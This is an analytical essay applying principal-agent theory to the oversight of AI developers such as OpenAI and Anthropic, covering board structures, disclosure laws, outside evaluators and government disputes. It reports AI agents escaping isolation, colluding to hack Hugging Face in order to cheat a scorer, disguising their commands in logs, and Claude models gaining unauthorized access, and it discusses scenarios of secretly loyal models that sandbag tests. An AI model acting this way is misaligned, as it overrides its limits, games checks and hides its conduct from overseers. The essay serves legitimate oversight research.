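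Extending Feaver's theory to AI developers is an inference, and so are the judgements below about whether control becomes easier or harder. Parts of the argument have been published. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains why company directors tend to favour stockholders over the public, and Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) describes how a developer's leaders could escape everyone's control. Some researchers also treat AI models as agents, but in this section the agent is the company.

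### When a government is a principal

The US federal government's authority over new models is unsettled. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* describes a 2026 executive order that rejected licensing and set up a voluntary 30-day process for giving federal agencies early access to models. The government also directed that Anthropic's Fable 5 model be temporarily restricted, because it believed someone had found a way around the model's safeguards. According to the article, it was unclear who had the authority to decide this. Officials, intelligence agencies, developers and cloud companies seem to have improvised.

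Executives reportedly now believe that the government expects early access to their models. A company that ignored this expectation might regret it but would not have broken a duty.

Delaware and California have a firmer claim to oversee OpenAI because it began as a charity. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) explains that the state's attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, who in this case are "all of humanity". OpenAI proposed a restructuring that would have ended the nonprofit's oversight of the business, but it kept the nonprofit in control after pressure from both states' attorneys general.

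### OpenAI's foundation

The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, controls a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company that must weigh a stated public purpose alongside its shareholders' returns. The Foundation owns 26 percent of the company (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public*), but its control comes from a special class of shares. Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) with OpenAI, these shares give the Foundation's board the sole power to appoint the company's directors. They also let the board remove directors, though Not For Private Gain, a group critical of the restructuring, notes that this power is not exclusive.

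The OpenAI Foundation's directors owe their duties to the nonprofit, its mission and the public. On safety and security, the company's directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' profits. Under OpenAI's rules, an internal group recommends safeguards, and the chief executive, Sam Altman, or a designated alternate makes the first decision on whether a model is safe enough. The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can halt a release even if the model meets the company's own risk thresholds.

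The committee's right to information is weaker than its right to intervene. Its chair, Zico Kolter, can attend all the company's board meetings and receives whatever safety information the company's directors receive, but this doesn't help him if executives keep a test result from the directors. A different clause might help, because it lets the Foundation call on the company's models, research and employees when it reasonably needs them for its mission. If the two sides disagree about what is reasonable, the Foundation's board decides. The Foundation could probably use this clause to borrow engineers and run its own tests.

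Many of the Foundation's directors also sit on the company's board, so they supervise a business they help to run. Ellen Aprill, a scholar of nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits." Delaware required at least two Foundation directors, including Kolter, to be off the company's board within a year. Directors on both boards must take annual training on whom they owe their duties to, and the company's own compliance officer helps to provide it.

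California's attorney general gets regular meetings with senior people from both bodies. The Foundation must also give 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change of control or of the company's mission. This gives the state time to prepare a legal challenge but does not let it veto the change.

### Anthropic's trust

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, is also a public benefit corporation. Its founders reasoned that stockholders normally have the exclusive right to elect, remove and sue directors, so directors have little reason to protect members of the public who bear the risks of AI. Anthropic therefore gave a special class of shares to a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company.

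According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed before selling shares to the public, the trust elects and can remove a majority of the directors (four of the seven). The seven co-founders hold 50.1 percent of the votes on general matters, including the election of the other three directors.

The trustees must serve the trust's purpose, but existing trustees choose new ones in consultation with Anthropic, and no outside body elects them. Kevin Frazier, a law scholar whom Stokel-Walker interviewed, called the arrangement "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals."

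The trust can dismiss directors but not executives, so it would need a board majority to replace the chief executive. A vacancy can deprive it of that majority. In *Anthropic's corporate structure*, the pseudonymous writer loops (2026) pointed out that one of the trust's four board seats was empty in early October 2026. Three of the six remaining directors were the trust's appointees, and the chief executive, one of the other three, could break ties.

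According to Anthropic's 2023 description of the trust, the trust has a right to be notified of actions that could significantly alter the company. The description lists no right to safety test results, and the trust agreement is not public. The board has a safety and risk committee, and KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* names its two members, both appointed by the trust. But Frazier had seen no explicit requirement that executives let the board decide whether to release a dangerous model.

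Large enough majorities of stockholders can also change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. The agent can therefore lawfully overrule one of its principals, which no army in a democracy can do.

OpenAI's Foundation has clearer power over a particular release than Anthropic's trustees, who are further removed from their company's profits. At both companies, the published powers to remove people are stronger than those to monitor them, which limits how much the threat of removal can deter.

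### What counts as shirking

Feaver could define shirking broadly because officers owe civilians general obedience. A developer owes a government only particular duties, so here shirking means departing from a stated duty in order to get its own way. The duty may come from a law, a contract, a charter or a formal safety commitment.

Suppose a developer must give a regulator its test results before each release. In the latest test, a model completes a cyberattack in 30 of 100 attempts. Executives who report this result and argue that the risk is acceptable are working, even if their argument is poor. They would be shirking if they reported only the 5 successes of an earlier version, whether or not the released model ever harmed anyone. Skipping a test the company had formally promised to run would also be shirking, and so would an insider secretly using a model for private ends.

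An AI developer can lawfully disagree with the government by lobbying against a bill, challenging a rule in court or turning down a contract. Anthropic's open refusal to let the Pentagon use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons was also lawful disagreement, unless the company had agreed to those uses. Executives have a stronger duty to their own board than the company has to the government. A chief executive who hides a workable option from the directors is shirking, like a general who offers a president one serious plan and two hopeless ones.

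A breach of duty can also come from incompetence. In November 2026 California sued OpenAI over a cyberattack that its experimental AI agents had carried out in July on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI had assured the public of strict control over such experiments but "ignored or missed signs" that agents had escaped. Ignoring the signs would be shirking. But if OpenAI missed them, it failed at a task it may have wanted to do well, and the threat of punishment would have helped only if more effort would have revealed them. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the state also accuses OpenAI of stonewalling its investigations. Stonewalling would be a clearer case of shirking if OpenAI withheld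 information it was legally required to provide.

### Secret loyalty and exclusive access

Forethought, a research organisation, argues that advanced AI could let a developer's leaders stage a coup with hardly any human help.

Even dictators have always needed soldiers, officials and workers, who can refuse to cooperate. AI systems that replace these people and obey one person would remove that check. In one of Forethought's scenarios, a chief executive replaces the company's researchers with obedient AI systems and orders them to make the next generation secretly loyal to the executive. Each generation builds the same loyalty into its successor. Eventually the armed forces deploy these secretly loyal systems, which pass military security tests and later help the executive seize power.

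Leaders could also keep the strongest models for themselves. Developers already use new models internally for months before releasing them, and executives could demand unmonitored access, citing security or productivity. They could then use the models to plan political strategy, hack military systems or design weapons. If a model were secretly loyal to them, they could tell it to do badly in tests so that outsiders would underestimate it.

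Feaver's deterrent would fail because both detection and punishment would become less likely. Auditors might have weaker AI than the company, and few employees would be left to raise an alarm. Punishment would be harder because AI systems loyal to a dismissed executive might not obey the successor, whereas MacArthur's staff obeyed his.

Forethought bases its argument on scenarios that, it wrote in April 2025, required AI far more advanced than any that existed. At that time, planting a secret loyalty in a prominent model took so much technical work that colleagues would probably have noticed, but automating AI research would remove those colleagues. Christiano (2026) reports in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* that OpenAI predicts AI might be able to do this research entirely by itself within 18 months, though his own estimate runs from several months to several years. Forethought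 recommends auditing models for secret loyalties and applying security rules to senior executives too. Both would be easier to introduce while companies still depend on many human researchers.

### How developers differ from armies

AI executives accept subordination less readily than military officers do, which makes them harder for boards and governments to control. Officers swear an oath and learn to see obedience to civilians as honourable. Executives generally accept that they must follow the law, but not that officials have a right to be wrong about their products. Founders may think they know best. Anthropic's filing, which KSL quotes, describes its co-founders as "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission." Boards can't count on acceptance either, since OpenAI's directors dismissed Altman in 2023 and he was back four days later.

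AI developers are harder for governments to control than armies are, because a state owns its army's weapons and can reassign them by order, while a developer owns its models. According to the Cairo Review, a direct takeover would raise questions about compensation, liability and the Constitution that would be hard to resolve quickly. Boards don't have this problem, because they already direct the company's property. Developers do rely on other firms for computing power, and these suppliers can act as fire alarms. Amazon's cloud business, for example, reportedly alerted officials to the problem with Fable 5.

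A government that buys AI can replace a developer more easily than it can replace its army, because it has only one army but can choose among several developers. It can also compare the developers' results, as Wood wants civilians to do with the armed services. But a company that loses a government contract can keep training models. Forethought also expects rising costs and faster progress to leave fewer leading developers, so the government may have less choice in future. Boards can replace a chief executive, but they would struggle to replace hundreds of researchers who left in protest.

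Commercial rivals make control harder because they widen the preference gap. An army that delays an operation for more checks doesn't lose its customers. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's revenue was $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or about $5.6 billion a month. Suppose a month of extra tests would cost a company of that size 5 percent of one month's revenue, or $280 million. If it skipped the tests, it would have a 50 percent chance of detection and, once detected, a 50 percent chance of punishment. To deter it, the penalty would have to be at least

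$280 million ÷ (0.5 × 0.5) = $1.12 billion

A rule that delayed every developer equally would hurt each of them less, since customers could not switch to a faster rival. Governments have this advantage over boards, which can delay only their own company. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's filing as saying that it won't slow down the most advanced AI development by itself and wants any such measure to cover the whole industry.

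Developers can also threaten to move, which makes control harder, especially for a single state. OpenAI agreed to keep its headquarters in California, but only as far as its directors' duties allow. The Foundation must give the state 21 days' notice before consenting to a move. A company that moved to Texas would still be subject to federal law. Leaving the United States would be harder, because the leading developers need the government's help with chips, power and permits.

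OpenAI's executives have more principals than an American general. The company's board and the Foundation oversee them, and the company also has duties to state and federal authorities. Avant's work on divided authority suggests that having more principals makes control harder. This matters less when the principals cooperate, as the attorneys general of Delaware and California did over OpenAI's restructuring.

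### When the government needs restraining

Better control of AI developers is desirable only if the principal can be trusted with it. Civilians lose their claim to a right to be wrong if a leader uses AI to avoid being voted out. Forethought lists heads of state, military officials and the leaders of AI developers among the people most likely to stage an AI-enabled coup.

A president could insist, as commander-in-chief, that military AI systems follow presidential orders. If the designers hadn't decided how the systems should respond to illegal orders, the systems might carry out orders that human soldiers would refuse. A developer that declined to build such systems would be protecting democratic control, but a government with full power over the developer could override that refusal.

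This is a good reason not to give a president sole control over developers. It is a weaker reason to leave developers unsupervised, since nobody elected their executives and Forethought considers leaders within AI projects the most likely source of secret loyalties. Forethought recommends building technical expertise in the legislature as well as the executive, buying military AI from several suppliers, and never letting one person direct enough military AI to stage a coup. Dividing authority this way would make it easier for a developer to resist a sensible safety order by appealing to another part of the government. But a president planning a coup would need more people to cooperate if no official could command a developer alone.

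## Monitoring AI developers

Dividing authority over AI developers does little good if the people who hold it don't know what the developers are doing. Most of what they know now comes from the developers themselves. The table lists the main ways to learn more, starting with the least intrusive.

| Form of oversight | What it reveals | Main cost | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published safety reports | What the company chooses to make public | Writing them, and reading them | The developer and its readers |
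| Disclosure laws | A fixed minimum of plans, tests and incidents | Paperwork, and officials who can understand it | The developer and taxpayers |
| Whistleblowers | What an insider happens to notice | The insider's job and friendships | Mostly the insider |
| Outside evaluation with confidential access | Internal evidence, within an agreed scope | Expert time and the risk of leaks | Donors, and the developer in kind |
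| Resident government evaluators | Daily work, including things nobody thought to ask for | A permanent expert staff | Taxpayers, or developers through fees |

### Reports and disclosure laws

Anthropic's 186-page *Risk Report*, published in August 2026, argues that the company's models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe through misalignment, which means pursuing aims that their developer did not intend. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* picks out two unflattering admissions in it, a case of unmonitored agents with access to sensitive resources and a production training run that trained a model directly on misaligned behavior. Anthropic volunteered these admissions, which makes the rest of the report easier to believe, but it also decided what to leave out.

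California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, sets a minimum for monitoring. Large developers must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and publish a report with each new frontier model. They must tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days and regularly send it summaries of the risks they see from using their models internally. They may redact trade secrets from what they publish, but they must describe the kind of information they removed and keep the full text for five years. These records would help an investigator who already suspected a false report, but the law doesn't provide for inspectors to look for false reports.

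SB 53's definition of an incident is also narrow. It covers loss of control that causes death or injury, and some kinds of deception by a model that show a materially higher risk of catastrophe. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, nobody was hurt, so lawyers could argue about whether OpenAI had to report the break-in.

Holding companies to their published promises gives them a reason to promise less. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) relays a complaint from Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate, that Anthropic had supplemented its safety policy with a weaker "frontier compliance framework" that contained nothing binding about models in internal use. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defended the change as necessary for flexibility and pointed out that Anthropic had argued for a stronger SB 53 than the one that passed.

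The European Union has more intrusive powers. Since August 2025 the AI Act has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The European Commission has been able to enforce these rules since August 2026. (The EU's July amendment postponed a separate set of duties, for high-risk AI systems.) If a developer's documents don't settle a question, the Commission can evaluate the model or appoint experts to do so, and their access can include source code. This gives the EU a legal basis for police-patrol monitoring, though it still needs people who can carry it out.

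### Two resignations

In September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and warned that AI could cause human extinction. According to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81* (2026), Coxon said that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly, and public attention to AI risk surged. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, personally estimated the chance of extinction within a decade at above 10 percent, though he judged current models low-risk.

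David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also quit by early October. He called the company's culture "broken", according to Digital Market Reports' *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (2026). OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when needed.

Both resignations worked as fire alarms because people noticed them, but they were less useful for telling an overseer where to look. Coxon warned of a danger whose probability a senior colleague still at the company openly put above 10 percent. Robinson's warning is more informative because someone who led the writing of the safety reports would know how far to trust them. But the complaint of a "broken" culture didn't identify a specific failure, such as a skipped test or a hidden result, so OpenAI could answer it with an equally general assurance. People who resign also lose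 access to the evidence, so they can usually raise the alarm only once.

SB 53 protects current employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. The company may not punish them, or use a contract to stop them, for reporting concerns to the state's attorney general, federal authorities or someone inside the company with the power to investigate. They must have reasonable cause to believe that a catastrophic risk poses a specific and substantial danger or that the company has broken the act. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for reports.

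Robinson would probably have qualified. An engineer on another team who found a hidden test result by chance might not have, although California's general whistleblower law protects employees who report suspected lawbreaking to the authorities. In the EU, protection for people who report breaches of the AI Act began in August 2026. Protection is weakest for people who report conduct that is dangerous but legal, and for people who go to the press. Employees may also own shares that would lose value if they spoke, and a ban on retaliation doesn't compensate them for that loss.

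### What METR saw at Anthropic

Outside evaluators can monitor a developer without waiting for somebody to resign. In October 2026, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates the most capable AI models, published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, which covers the company's August report. They worked only from the internal version, which contained material that Anthropic had kept out of the public one, and they describe their review as "relatively lightweight". They could compare the two versions, but they couldn't check either against the company's logs.

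Anthropic claimed that, as of July 2026, the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low. The reviewers' best guess was that this was right, mainly because the models' abilities were still limited and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Because their judgement rests mainly on what the models can't do, it has to be made again each time the models improve.

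The internal version also contained examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public. These led Jurkovic and colleagues to think that the company's monitoring of its own models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Someone who had only the public report would have overestimated that monitoring and had no way to discover the mistake.

Withholding the examples wasn't necessarily shirking, because a detailed account of how a model got past a monitor could help people who want to do the same. But a company could give that reason even if it withheld the examples to avoid embarrassment. Readers of the public version can't tell which motive it had, though an evaluator who sees the missing passages can at least form an opinion.

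Anthropic had the right to veto or redact this review but did neither. METR made small changes after hearing the company's comments but kept its conclusions. This reflects well on Anthropic, though the review agreed with the company's main claim. If a fifth of all reviews were hostile and companies vetoed half of those, only about 11 percent of published reviews would be hostile, and readers would think developers safer than they are.

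METR had much deeper access for two reports, published on November 5, on the risk that AI takes over AI research and speeds it up dangerously. Anthropic supplied extensive private data as well as its internal report. METR again agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risk was low, but thought it plausible that the models of mid-July had already crossed the threshold meant to give early warning of this danger.

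Deeper access led to heavier redaction. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. Anthropic said the cuts were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose where they depended on redacted material. METR added that much of this material had several plausible interpretations and Anthropic's own researchers were also uncertain about it.

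The three reviews cover different risks, so comparing them can't cleanly show how access changes an evaluator's verdict. None of them overturned Anthropic's claim that the risk was low, but the evaluators got a better idea of how well Anthropic could support that claim and how soon it might stop being true. Similarly, an earlier review by METR (2026), in May, found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. METR expected the company to update the public version.

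### Six days at OpenAI

After the break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI invited two METR staff members and a contractor from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, to its offices. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes what the three found in six days there. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from each other had found a way to communicate, and about 700 of them joined the attack. They seem mainly to have been trying to learn how an automated scorer worked so they could cheat on a test.

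The agents also researched how to falsify the records of their own actions. In roughly 7 percent of the transcripts that METR evaluated, an agent had disguised some of the commands it ran. All the cases METR saw were minor, but inspectors evidently can't assume a developer's logs are accurate, even when the developer has been honest.

OpenAI first planned a two-day visit, then invited the investigators back twice, once to answer questions about how it had built their datasets and once to provide a fuller set of transcripts. The extra time allowed the investigators to correct at least one mistake. They had thought "PHASEONE" was a stage of one of the agents' projects, and discovered only on the third visit that it was an agent's name.

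OpenAI also set the limits of METR's investigation. The company chose the dates to investigate and excluded earlier incidents in training, the later compromise of its own infrastructure, and its own investigation and planned fixes. METR could explain what the agents did, but it couldn't judge how well OpenAI was responding or fully examine whether the company had missed earlier warnings, as California now alleges in court. OpenAI could redact anything that wasn't public, and it allowed only thirty direct quotations from the agents' reasoning.

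To their credit, the investigators disclose another pressure in a footnote. They need good relations with AI companies, and they worried that their report might discourage other companies from inviting outsiders in after a serious incident. They write that this affected judgement calls in drafting and redaction, but they stand by their substantive conclusions. An inspector with a legal right to enter would have much less reason to worry about the company's goodwill.

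METR has called for independent investigations into the root causes of such incidents. The Decoder reports that investigators would examine whether particular training runs had reinforced the behavior and whether the developer's planned remedies would work. A full investigation could take weeks or months.

### Evaluators on the premises

In September 2026 Amodei proposed that every leading developer give outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", and compared them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. A month later Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun to receive such access. The stated aim is to close the gap between the evaluators' understanding of the company's systems and the company's own, which is where principal-agent theory starts.

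Anthropic has given six METR employees company equipment, workspace and access to internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can still require them to redact certain sensitive findings. But Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that the company has given up the veto it held over the October review.

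*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff and no authority that Anthropic couldn't revoke. The essay also quotes METR's admission that some of its employees have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and that it shares a research center with some of them. An accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would normally have a conflict of interest.

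The October terms dealt with the veto but not with these objections. A bank supervisor's authority comes from the law, while METR's access depends on Anthropic's continued consent. Gyges is right that this falls well short of regulation. But a monitor with no power over a company can still make misconduct more likely to come to light, and METR's planned review seems to have done so before its team arrived. In July Anthropic had disclosed three incidents in which its Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organisations' systems during tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that in August, staff preparing transcripts for METR's review found a set that their first search had missed, which contained a fourth incident.

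Members of Congress have proposed giving evaluators legal backing. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) compares three proposals. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would provide for evaluations but set no binding federal safety standards for models to meet. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require government approval before a developer releases an advanced model, which would give developers a reason to answer evaluators' questions.

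The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside the companies, where they could learn about a model while developers were training it and using it internally. A check made only at release would come too late for that. The bill is still a discussion draft with one Republican backer, and most of its measures would take 18 months to start. None of the three proposals was law in early December 2026.

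Anthropic had circulated its own draft bill, which Politico published in October. The draft would not have required evaluators to have a license. This would have brought more of them into the field quickly, but it might also have let developers look for lenient ones. The draft would also have overridden some state laws. Anthropic conceded that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). Mowshowitz thought the draft was stronger than the FRONTIER Act in some ways and weaker in others. He doubted that it was better than passing nothing, given how much state law it would have replaced.

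### What makes it expensive

Money is a small part of what monitoring requires. METR (2025) asked donors for about $5 million for each of its main lines of work in the following year. Anthropic took in about that much revenue every 40 minutes in the third quarter of 2026. METR's standard policy is not to take payment from the companies it assesses, but it accepts free use of their models. OpenAI gave it free use worth about $400,000, so the company supplied much of what METR needed to investigate it.

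People who can do this work are harder to find. Evaluators have to understand how tests of a model can mislead, including when the model behaves well only because it is being tested. Anthropic also expects them to hold no shares in the company they evaluate, but people with that understanding can usually get a job, with shares, at a developer. A government would hire from the same small group, probably at lower pay. When Anthropic's arrangement became public, Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, pointed out that access doesn't make up for a shortage of skill.

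Secrecy adds to the shortage. Developers fear leaks to rivals, so METR restricts its most sensitive information to the researchers directly involved, who use codenames even with colleagues. This protects the developer, but fewer people can catch an evaluator's mistake.

Monitoring can delay a developer's work, which helps its rivals, and developers can exaggerate this harm more easily than any other. Evaluators may spend much of a review learning how the company's systems work. Those who already work there could start sooner and ask better questions. Resident evaluators might therefore delay a developer less than a series of outsiders who each start from nothing, although residents are more intrusive and the risk of collusion is higher.

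### Can AI do the checking?

After finding the fourth incident, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts. A first scan for signs of internet access flagged 9.2 million of them, and Claude reviewed those. If people had spent a single minute on each flagged transcript, the work would have taken

9,200,000 ÷ 60 ≈ 153,000 hours,

or about 77 years for one person working 2,000 hours a year. So AI has already made some audits possible that nobody could have afforded before. Anthropic reports that the scan found the four known incidents again and nothing else as serious.

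Anthropic's first search had also used AI, and it missed the fourth incident because nobody had told it to search the files where the incident was recorded. How far to trust such tools depends on why they miss incidents. Suppose a developer's logs contain five serious incidents and a tool catches each one 60 percent of the time. If its errors are independent, it misses all five only about 1 percent of the time (0.4⁵). But if all five are in files that nobody told it to search, it misses them every time. Because AI reduces the work of reading, human evaluators may now do the most good by checking that the search covers everything it should.

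Claude was also reviewing Claude, so it may share the blind spots of the models it reviews. METR, too, had to delegate much of its analysis at OpenAI to AI agents that it called "often-unreliable". Evaluators could use another company's model, but then they would have to let a rival's system read the transcripts.

The same difficulty limits how far developers can check one another. They have the skills and the motive to find a competitor's mistakes, as the admirals did when they criticized the Air Force's bomber in 1949. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's released models and published the results. But the evidence that mattered most to METR in November was information that Anthropic wanted to keep from other developers. Rivals can test a released model, but they are unlikely to see a developer's training or internal use of its models, and they have little reason to expose a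 shortcut that they take themselves.

A single evaluator with access to several companies can make some of the same comparisons without passing secrets between them. METR tried this in early 2026, when Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot study of the risks from AI agents inside their companies. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, the companies' redactions left out nothing important to its conclusions, apart from exceptions marked in the text. But participation was voluntary, so a developer with something to hide could have stayed out.

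### Should restraint earn lighter oversight?

OpenAI paused some of its training twice in 2026. Axios reported that on August 18 the company announced a two-week pause of some reinforcement learning, in which models learn from rewards. From September 20 to October 1, it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models because a research model had gained limited internet access. OpenAI reports in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that frontier training now runs without live internet access and that a central system can now stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order.

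Feaver suggested that civilians could reward obedient officers with autonomy, and a government could offer developers a similar bargain. Whether a pause should earn that reward depends on how many developers with a wider preference gap would also pause, just as a garage's long guarantee is informative in Spence's example because worse garages are less willing to offer one. Suppose that half of all developers have a narrow gap, and that 80 percent of these would pause after such an incident. If 40 percent of the rest would also pause, because a short pause does them little harm and looks responsible, then a developer that pauses has a 2 in 3 chance of having a narrow gap. If the pause were long enough to do serious harm to the developer's business, and inspectors confirmed that the computers had stopped, perhaps only 10 percent of the rest would pause, and the chance would rise to 8 in 9.

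An 11-day pause after an alarming incident seems to have been a fairly small sacrifice for OpenAI, although stopping the most capable models must have set it back somewhat. The pause is also little evidence of what the company would do under more pressure from a rival.

A regulator would also learn less from lighter monitoring, so it could instead offer a faster review or fewer duplicate reports and keep its access to the logs. It could also test the safeguards directly by having an inspector order a halt without warning and time it. A developer that stopped within 35 seconds every time for a year would have a better claim to fewer drills than one that had announced two pauses.

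## Punishing AI developers

If a developer failed such a drill, someone would need the power to punish it, and its executives would have to expect the punishment. Since 2023, OpenAI's board, the Pentagon and the state of California have each acted against a leading developer or its chief executive, with very different results.

### OpenAI's board in November 2023

On November 17, 2023, four of the six directors of OpenAI's nonprofit dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. The other two directors were Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president, who lost his post as chairman and resigned the same day.

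Investors and staff began pressing for Altman's return almost at once. Microsoft had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI, and employees expected to sell shares in a deal that valued the company at about $86 billion. Talks failed on Sunday, and the board named its second interim chief executive in three days. On Monday Microsoft offered jobs to Altman, Brockman and colleagues who wanted to follow them. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave unless the board resigned, including Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, who had voted for the dismissal. Late on Tuesday the directors agreed to take Altman back, and three of the four who had dismissed him left the board.

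The board had the legal power to dismiss Altman but too little support to make the dismissal last. Unlike MacArthur's staff, OpenAI's employees refused to work under a successor, and Microsoft's offer to hire them meant they could refuse without risking their careers. The directors had given investors almost no warning and employees no detailed reasons, so a better-prepared dismissal might have lasted.

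It is less clear whether Altman had shirked. Keeping the directors uninformed would count as shirking, and Helen Toner, one of the four, said in 2024 that the board had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter. A law firm that reviewed the episode for OpenAI concluded that the board had acted within its discretion, but that Altman's conduct did not require his removal. Either way, the directors lost more than Altman did, so other executives had little reason to fear their own boards afterwards.

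The 2025 restructuring gave OpenAI's Foundation power over the company's directors, but it did not remove the threat that defeated the 2023 board. Researchers can still leave together, and a fight could still reduce the value of their shares. The bigger change is that the attorneys general of Delaware and California now supervise commitments that OpenAI made to them. Employees can't force out an attorney general by threatening to resign. But an attorney general can't simply dismiss a chief executive, and a court case takes much longer than the five days in which the 2023 board was defeated.

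### The Pentagon's ultimatum to Anthropic

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic began over the terms of a contract. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) reconstructs the dispute from emails and sworn statements. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for military users allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence but prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Anthropic could enforce these limits only through the contract, because it could neither see how the military used its Claude models nor switch them off.

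That fall the Pentagon asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" instead. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Hegseth ordered officials to put similar language into every contract for AI services. On February 24 he gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a "supply chain risk", a label Congress created to keep saboteurs out of sensitive military systems. Or he might use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the limits.

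Anthropic refused publicly on February 26. The next afternoon, just over an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then announced the designation and told military contractors to stop all business with the company, even business unrelated to the military. He signed the formal determination on March 3. OpenAI had announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break. Amodei reportedly called the safeguards in that deal "safety theater" when speaking to Anthropic's employees.

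### Two courts, two answers

Hegseth had used two different laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin ruled on August 27 that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism and had given it no chance to respond first. She struck down one designation and blocked the government-wide ban and the order to contractors, but the Pentagon remained free to choose another supplier.

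On September 25 an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation 2–1. According to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026), the majority found the Pentagon's decision reasonable and rejected the claim of retaliation. The Pentagon can therefore keep removing Claude from its systems and bar its use in defense work.

Anthropic asked the full appeals court on October 13 to rehear the case. In its petition, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), Anthropic warned of unchecked power over all contractors, "absent any evidence of hostility or bad motive." The request was still pending on November 20, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably take the case, because since 2018 it had reversed three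 major rulings that had favoured the executive.

### Who decides what is lawful use?

The Pentagon's best argument is that elected officials, within the law, decide how the country fights, and that a supplier that reserves a say over lawful uses substitutes its executives' judgment for theirs. The Pentagon's practical worry was that an operation might depend on a company's permission. Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who led the negotiations, said that Anthropic once proposed that the military call it in real time to request an exception to one of its limits. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) defended the Pentagon for the America First Policy Institute, an advocacy group, arguing that such reserved control creates uncertainty in operations. But Thayer also accepts that a company may "criticize the government and decline its business."

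Anthropic argued that it had kept to terms the Pentagon had accepted. While those terms were in force, the Pentagon had given the company a top-secret clearance after 18 months of vetting. Amodei agreed that the military, not private companies, makes military decisions. He said that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that existing law had not anticipated what AI could do in surveillance. He also said that Anthropic would help the Pentagon change suppliers if it wanted different terms.

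Anthropic has the stronger argument on the contract. The civilians' right to be wrong doesn't oblige a company to sell something it never agreed to sell. Congress can create such an obligation, and the Defense Production Act might have done so here, but Hegseth only threatened to use that law.

### Punishment for shirking, or pressure?

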